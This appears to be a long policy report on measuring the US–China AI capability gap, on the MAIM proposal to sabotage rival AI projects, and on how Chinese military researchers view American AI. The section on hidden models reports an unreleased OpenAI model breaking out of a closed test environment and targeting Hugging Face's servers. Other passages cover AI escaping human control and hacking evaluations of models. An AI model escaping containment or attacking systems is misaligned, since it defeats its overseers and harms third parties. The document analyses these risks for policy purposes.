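A statistical program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each of five fields equally. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

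On an easy test, the same difference in ability barely shows in the scores. If DeepSeek V4 gets 97%, GPT-5.5 should get 99.8%. This is a good reason to be wary of gaps given in percentages. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. China may well have been catching up, but scores also bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, don't have units of equal size, so nobody can say how much ability a given rise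 in score represents.

### From scores to months

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by measuring the gap as a length of time. They find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, Chinese or otherwise, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

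*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the long attack weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind, and thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models.

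American companies have also estimated the lead. In the Stanford FSI podcast from the summer of 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said "six to nine months". The best guess of his counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, was about six. Neither explained the method. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying, so it has some interest in how people see the lead, but it also knows its own models better than any outside tester. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

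The lowest recent figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model. But the same article also reports that Kimi trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
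| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as read by CAISI | about 2 months | DeepSeek V4 with American models |
| EconoTimes | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro with one closed American model |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | All open-weight models with closed ones, since January 2026 |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | Hacking by open-weight models |
| OpenAI, on the Stanford FSI podcast | about 6 months | Not explained |
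| Anthropic, on the same podcast | 6–9 months | Not explained |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | Chinese with American models, since 2023 |
| CAISI | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 with American models, in five fields |

Some of the differences between estimates come from timing. The lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. An estimate made in release week will therefore nearly always show a shorter lag than an average over a year.

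Good-faith assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that Moonshot called it comparable to the best available American models, including Claude Fable. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Moonshot's own benchmark results were more modest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks in those results, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

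A week after the release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. This is strong evidence about one kind of hacking, but it doesn't show how Kimi K3 compares in mathematics or office work.

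The same lag in months is also a larger gap in ability when the leader improves faster. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a rival who stays seven months behind is twice as far behind in ability as before.

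### Chips, buildings, money and people

A country's chip supply limits both how it trains models and how many people can use them. Chhabra said on the Stanford FSI podcast, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." He said that the heads of Chinese laboratories complain about a shortage of compute, and that the makers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already struggling to meet demand. But counting only the chips that China makes or legally imports understates the computing power available to Chinese companies. The host, Colin Kahl, mentioned smuggled Nvidia chips and reports of Chinese companies renting data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

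Even a perfect count of a rival's compute would be a poor guide to the quality of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest may have used more. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

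Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100. In 90 days it does about 3.1 × 10^21, so doing 10^26 operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, together they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as many ordinary commercial data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) treats Kaplan's figure as bad news for any agreement that would rely on monitoring compute.

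Satellite photographs are much better at ruling out a giant project than a modest one. A site that draws a gigawatt needs substations, cooling equipment and years of construction, so it would be hard to hide. An analyst can estimate how much computing the site could support from its cooling and power supply, but cannot tell which chips are inside or whether they are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

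Spending figures have a similar weakness. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, but private investment excludes state money, and Chhabra describes Chinese subsidies as very heavy. Much American spending also goes toward serving customers. A company that copies a rival's results can make more progress than its spending suggests.

Research publications and staffing also offer evidence of a rival's AI capability. According to the AI Index, China produced 41% of the top AI papers, which is good evidence of talent but weak evidence of what its companies are building. A halt in publication can be more revealing, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Job advertisements are another clue, and Jean-Stanislas Denain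 of Epoch AI discusses Chinese ones in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Staff numbers will become a worse guide to capability as AI takes over more of the research.

Military use is the hardest of these to judge. An army may gain more from using a mediocre model in every headquarters than from having a brilliant one in a laboratory, and procurement notices show what it has bought but not whether it works. Hacking tests come closest to measuring a military ability directly. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the test shows that Kimi K3 could break into a small, badly protected network, but not whether the Chinese armed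 forces use it.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed its first model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched the finished version of o1 in mathematics and coding.

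Schmidt probably underrated a rival when he gave his estimate, since the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months. Many investors had made the same mistake. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

Many reports that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million largely misread the company's figure. It came from the technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, which multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The estimate covered only V3's final training run. It excluded earlier research and experiments, as the report stated, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Commentators then compared it with an American laboratory's total spending.

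Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the time that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the steady fall in training costs. He was also arguing for export controls, but later measurements fit his account better than the panic or Schmidt's figure of two or three years.

DeepSeek had published V3 and the report, including the cost figure and its caveat, about a month before the markets fell, so none of this depended on secret information. A comparable Soviet document would have been very valuable to American analysts in the 1950s.

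### What stays hidden

AI companies do not release every model they have. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. In July 2026, outsiders learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because OpenAI reported that the model had broken out of a closed environment during a test and targeted the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Holding models back distorts the lag in a predictable way:

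true lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release.

Suppose the public lag is seven months. If American companies sit on their models for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is ten months. If the Americans wait two months and the Chinese wait six, it is three. (These delays are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.)

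Improvements in training methods are even harder to see. METR based its estimate that progress had doubled on unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. A foreign intelligence service making the same estimate would have far less evidence.

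AI companies could disclose more themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside these companies, and proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work and how the companies use their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This is the closest the companies have come to offering a common unit. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

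Chhabra thinks the American lead would be about 18 months instead of six to nine without distillation, which is training a model on a better one's answers. That would mean copying has cut the lead by half or more, but this is a company's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Baker was more cautious, saying that Chinese researchers would have very capable models anyway. Each company can see only the copying on its own service, so none of them knows the total.

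Distillation may also make a model look better than it is. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, so a developer distilling their models would collect few good answers.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what China can do alone should be kept separate from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The distinction matters most if American companies slow down. A Chinese developer that relies on copying would close in on them but struggle to pass them, while one with its own methods could keep advancing.

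### Who assesses rival AI

CAISI and the British institute publish the most detailed government assessments. CAISI has tested DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the best Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American models. These assessments report test results, which is less than American intelligence analysts have had to provide since the Iraq inquiries.

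CAISI gives a margin of error for DeepSeek V4's score, 28 points either way, but not for its estimate of how many months the model trails the American frontier. The frontier score rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5, which DeepSeek V4 roughly matches, and GPT-5.5. At that pace, 28 points equals about half a month of progress. Switching from CAISI's benchmarks to DeepSeek's moved the estimated lag by six months, so the margin leaves out most of the uncertainty about the lag.

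The reports contain no dissents, and CAISI does not say what would make it change its eight-month figure. UK AISI does better by saying which way its method probably errs and warning that its results do not predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that American models made in April 2026.

Politicians have been less careful. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and thanked President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI therefore works for a department that has publicly committed itself to the view that American AI is dominant, though that doesn't make its tests wrong.

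The intelligence agencies say less in public. Their annual threat assessment of March 2025 judged that China "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95%) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement is about China's ambition, not how close China is to achieving it.

The closest thing to a published dissent comes from outside government and concerns an American company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers can see exactly where the two disagree, whereas no government has published anything comparable about Chinese AI.

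### Where the errors are likely to fall

Outsiders can test the models that China has released, so a false alarm about them as large as the missile gap is unlikely. Exaggeration is more likely in the week a model is released, when only the developer's own figures are available, and in claims about models that nobody outside China has seen.

Outsiders are more likely to miss an AI threat than they were to miss a missile threat, because a better training method needs no launch sites or construction crews. If they have a 20% chance of noticing a secret Chinese model as good as the best American one, finding no sign of it should cut the odds that it exists by only a fifth. People who judge China's AI capability by its chips and spending are especially likely to underrate it, as Schmidt's estimate and Kaplan's figures both suggest.

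The American lead in AI can also disappear much faster than a lead in missiles. If the Soviet Union had stolen the plans for American ICBMs, it would still have had to build the missiles. If China stole the trained parameters of the best American model, it would immediately have a model of the same quality, whatever the last estimate of its lag had been. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, but if it kept the theft secret, its published benchmark scores would not change.

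## 2025 and 2026: proposals to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects

In March 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is a proposal for preventive attack, because the sabotage would come before the rival's AI was finished. The most likely targets are the United States and China, which, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, have large nuclear arsenals.

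### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that lost control would put everyone in danger, while one that kept control might invent weapons that could defeat any army or even disable other countries' nuclear forces. They compare such a country's advantage to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The RAND researcher Mazarr quotes this passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* before criticising the idea.

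They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. A country a few months ahead might then leave the others far behind. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. That is worst-case reasoning, though much milder than Dick Cheney's rule. The fact that no one has ruled out the danger is a good reason to spy on rival laboratories, but it is not enough to justify a strike.

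Under the proposal, a state would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and would strike data centres only if the rival persisted. States would tell each other which activities would provoke the harsher steps, and would eventually agree on inspections.

The threat is supposed to deter because a state that expects to lose its project has less reason to fund it, and because a state whose rivals' projects are just as vulnerable doesn't need to race for fear that they will win. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM as the successor to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first.

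In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called in 2023 for an international treaty to halt frontier AI development. Member states would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. They would be enforcing a limit they had agreed on, whereas MAIM can begin with each state judging for itself when a rival has gone too far.

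Hendrycks and his co-authors also mean MAIM as a prediction. They think great powers will want to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone proposes it, and that agreed steps and limits would make this less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore answer critics who warn about poor intelligence and sudden escalation by saying that these dangers come from building superintelligence, not from MAIM. This is partly right, but adopting a doctrine adds pressure to attack on doubtful evidence, because a government prepares plans for carrying it out and loses credibility if a rival crosses an announced line and nothing happens.

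### Is there a recognisable threshold?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has nothing comparable. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, and propose fully autonomous AI research instead. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation by themselves.

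A rival would find it hard to tell when research has become autonomous, because the change happens inside a company and by degrees, as people check less and less of the work. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found much of the evidence ambiguous, and a foreign intelligence service would have less evidence. Jason Ross Arnold makes the general point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

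Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tried to find the limit. But a company that lets its AI do a little more of the research each month may not know that it has crossed a foreign government's threshold, whereas a state that blacks out another country's power grid knows it has done something drastic, and so does the victim.

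Abecassis has argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest it would take months to years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that this pace would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless a breakthrough caught it by surprise.

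Slower AI progress makes an attack easier to time but also less necessary. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improves military power only gradually, other states can keep up with projects of their own. An attack is therefore both necessary and possible only if AI advances fast enough to leave rivals behind but slowly enough for them to see it coming. Recursive self-improvement lasting months or years might meet both conditions, so the argument for MAIM still holds, but it depends on a rather specific forecast.

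Mazarr doubts that forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a rival is about to win.

### Could an attack work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They say that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

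Mazarr, who had earlier criticised MAIM in an essay with Iskander Rehman and another RAND colleague, says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Even if he is right, an attack could still slow a project, which takes much less than stopping it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's computing power doubles every year and an attack does not change that rate. Destroying 30% of it would set the rival back about six months, and destroying 90% would set it back more than three years. The more widely a country spreads its data centres, the closer the delay would be to six months.

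A six-month delay could still matter, since most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. But the victim could retaliate in kind, and if each side delayed the other by six months, the gap between them would not change.

The engineers' knowledge and any copies of the model stored elsewhere would also survive an attack on buildings. An ordinary commercial data centre can supply enough computing for some leading models, so the decisive training run might not take place at the giant site visible in satellite photographs. Running a huge number of AI systems as researchers would need far more chips, which makes an autonomous research programme an easier target than a single model.

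MAIM also depends on targets staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want an AI industry that can survive an attack. It is hard to see how a company could stay open to sabotage by China but safe from thieves, terrorists and every other government, since the same defences often work against all of them.

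### Would the threat deter?

Rehman and his colleagues raise a simple objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the project too, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, trying is worth

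(1 − *s*) × 100 − 10.

This is positive unless *s* is above 90%. If successful sabotage also brought punishment worth another 100, the state would give up at any *s* above 45%. But harsher punishment widens the conflict, which the gradual steps are meant to avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. In the example, if protection raised the cost of trying from 10 to 20, the state would give up at any *s* above 80%. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so the net effect is uncertain.

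The calculation also assumes that a state which gives up is no worse off than before. If it expects a rival to finish first and dominate it, giving up could be worth −50, and then even certain sabotage would not deter it, because trying and failing is worth −10. Under MAIM, the state could prevent that outcome by sabotaging the rival as well. That works only while both sides can do it, and a country with weak intelligence services or a much smaller AI industry might doubt its own ability. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

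They also want sabotage to serve two conflicting purposes. They say it can deter even when the victim cannot tell who was responsible, which is true if the victim learns that such projects tend to fail. But they also want the early steps to warn a rival that it is approaching a limit, which requires the rival to know who is warning it. A company that finds a ruined training run may blame its own engineers, a criminal gang or the wrong country.

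RAND's critics also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. That is fair if the rival really is seeking dominance, but a state that wants AI for economic growth, or fears being second, might build the same data centres, and the attacker would have to tell the difference. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to the Bush strategy of 2002 when they treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat, because that substitutes the size of a danger for evidence that an attack is coming.

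They themselves compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. Five months later that effort turned into a much longer war, against a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with superintelligence could do great harm to a nuclear-armed rival but could not force it to submit while the rival could still destroy its cities. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure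 against invasion. Even spectacular economic growth from AI would not overcome this protection. To force a nuclear-armed rival to submit, the leading country would need to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. If the enemy had 200 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per weapon. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an operation beforehand, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success. A superintelligence also could not predict a choice that a commander made by tossing a coin in private.

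The arithmetic treats each weapon separately, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable many at once. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems more rigorously from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. IAPS also thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and intervened.

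A perfect defence looks harder still, because it would have to deal with decoys, missiles that change course and weapons that do not arrive by missile. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile shield that works. In 1976 Team B worried about a Soviet submarine detector that never appeared, but its absence is weak evidence about what an AI researcher much more capable than any human might invent. Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and leaders, though he considers this fanciful. He refuses to base policy on the assumption that AI could have unlimited powers, because the only rational response would then be to destroy all such research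 everywhere, including one's own.

Fearon's argument is stronger on present evidence, but it does not rule out two dangers. First, AI could still give a country an advantage in a limited war, for instance by helping China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Second, AI could escape human control. This risk is half of the case for MAIM, and Fearon says he has no considered view on it. Nuclear weapons would not deter an escaped AI. But such an AI would also threaten the country that built it, so a rival could offer that country evidence of a risk both would want to avoid, as well as making threats.

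Katzke and Futerman approach the question from the other side. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because people who want the United States to race assume so. China and Russia would then have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They might gamble on a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that neither side would want a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

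- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed.
- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves, in which case the United States might lose.

Racing and attacking both lose much of their purpose if Fearon is right, but become more tempting and more dangerous if he is wrong. A government is inconsistent if it assumes a decisive advantage when arguing for its own project but drops that assumption when predicting how its rivals will react.

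### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask how likely a preventive war over AGI is. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine its politics, so their conclusion does not depend on the technology falling short of expectations. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

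They identify four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger

An attack looks attractive only if all four point towards war. A leader who expects a huge shift in power may still hold back because an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war, and one with an easy target may see no need to attack it.

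Burdette and Demelash apply this framework to three scenarios for how the pressure could lead to war. They find that war is improbable, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Judging by the framework's variables, this may be because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation.

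RAND's finding that the leader is the more likely attacker fits poorly with MAIM, which is mainly about states that are falling behind and want to stop the leader. On current estimates, the leader would be the United States. The low absolute probability of an attack is supported by the one comparable case, in which the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

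In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the study that the risk depends largely on whether leaders believe in AGI (Clark 2025). He quotes its finding that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs matter more than whether they are true, because leaders have to decide before anyone knows.

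Two leaders could look at the same photographs of a rival's data centres and reach very different conclusions about whether to attack, depending on their estimates of four probabilities. Each multiplies the chances that the project will succeed soon, that success would give a decisive advantage, that the rival would use it to dominate others, and that an attack would stop the project.

| | Doubtful leader | Convinced leader |
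|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds soon | 50% | 90% |
| Success gives a decisive advantage | 20% | 80% |
| Rival uses it to dominate | 50% | 80% |
| Attack stops the project | 40% | 40% |
| Risk that an attack removes | 2% | 23% |

Suppose both leaders think an attack has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be as bad as domination. Even if they agree about everything a satellite could show them, the doubtful leader thinks an attack would create more than twice the risk it removes, while the convinced leader thinks it would remove more than four times the risk it creates.

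Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, so their advice could easily produce either kind of leader. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks countries will need more than a few years after that to put it to wide use. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises in which the participants who thought getting AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

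Clark warns that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be worse, since they would then have no reason to prepare for the dangers. But to favour an attack, a leader must believe more than that AI will be powerful. The leader must also believe that the advantage would come suddenly and last, and that force could prevent it without unacceptable losses. Those claims are much less certain, and advisers can say so. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that first-mover advantages in war are smaller than they look, because armies adapt and decisive victories between great powers are hard to achieve even with perfect intelligence.

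### What an attacker would have to know

An attack on a nuclear-armed country's AI projects could be justified only if the attacker had good answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Could an attacker know in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rival close to automating AI research? | Spies or inspectors inside the company | Possibly, though the company itself may be unsure |
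| Would success give it a decisive advantage? | Mostly theory, until somebody succeeds | Probably not |
| Would it try to dominate others, or lose control? | Leaders' private discussions, safety practices | Rarely |
| Would an attack cause a long enough delay? | The location of chips, copies and key staff | Partly |
| Would the rival limit its retaliation? | Past conduct, private warnings | Not with confidence |

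Israel could answer the most important of these questions before it bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, because the reactor was a single building with one plausible purpose. A data centre has many ordinary uses, and its contents can be moved elsewhere before a strike.

Better spying would help with only some of the questions. A spy in a laboratory could not find out whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, because the people who work there do not know. The clearest evidence would be a demonstration of overwhelming power, and by then an attack might be too late.

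Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly object that a government that waits for good answers may wait too long. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a state can hide. But the evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Suspicion is enough to justify espionage. Secretly disrupting a training run requires stronger evidence, because the victim may mistake an intrusion into its networks for the start of a larger attack. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country requires answers to all five questions, which no government could have on present knowledge.

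A nuclear power that fears a disarming strike can also make its own weapons harder to find and destroy, which doesn't require it to recognise any threshold in a rival's research. Fearon thinks this is possible even against a very capable AI, although he warns that the resulting arms competition would be costly and dangerous. This precaution would protect the country if its fear proved right, without starting a war if it was mistaken. It would do nothing about an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

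## How each side reads the other's AI, and ways to lower the risk of a crisis

Chinese military researchers fear that American AI will make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. American officials worry that China is catching up in military AI, while Chinese writers worry that China is falling further behind. Such fears could lead either government to build more weapons or to leave itself less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the danger. The two countries began new talks on AI in the autumn of 2026 but have so far agreed on little that either could check.

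### What Chinese military researchers write

*China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times article of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and researchers in these studies warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike those missiles faster. Two authors at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

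Even if that forecast is right, it would matter less than it seems to. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so the time between spotting a Chinese launcher and destroying it would fall from 45–60 minutes to a little over 30. A launcher on a lorry could still drive away in that time, so China would have more to fear from AI that could track the lorry as it moved.

Military researchers may also have reasons to stress a rival's strength, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* checked the Chinese sources behind an earlier Times report and found little evidence of a major change in nuclear doctrine. Published studies are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what leaders have decided. Still, the worry seems to extend beyond researchers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua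 University told the Times that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI now had a key role on the battlefield, citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran.

These fears are about what the United States may become able to do, and nobody has reported that Chinese leaders expect an attack soon. Soviet fears in 1983 were probably of the same kind.

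Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spent about six months reading an earlier set of some 130 Chinese articles, published from 2020 to 2022, mostly in journals run by the Chinese armed forces, state arms companies and military universities. People in Washington had kept telling him that China was catching up in military AI and cared less about the risks, but he was never satisfied with their evidence. Some said, for example, that China spent $100 billion a year on AI, when his centre's estimate was closer to $10 billion. He describes what he found in the articles in a podcast, McBrien, Bresnick and Patja's *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (2024).

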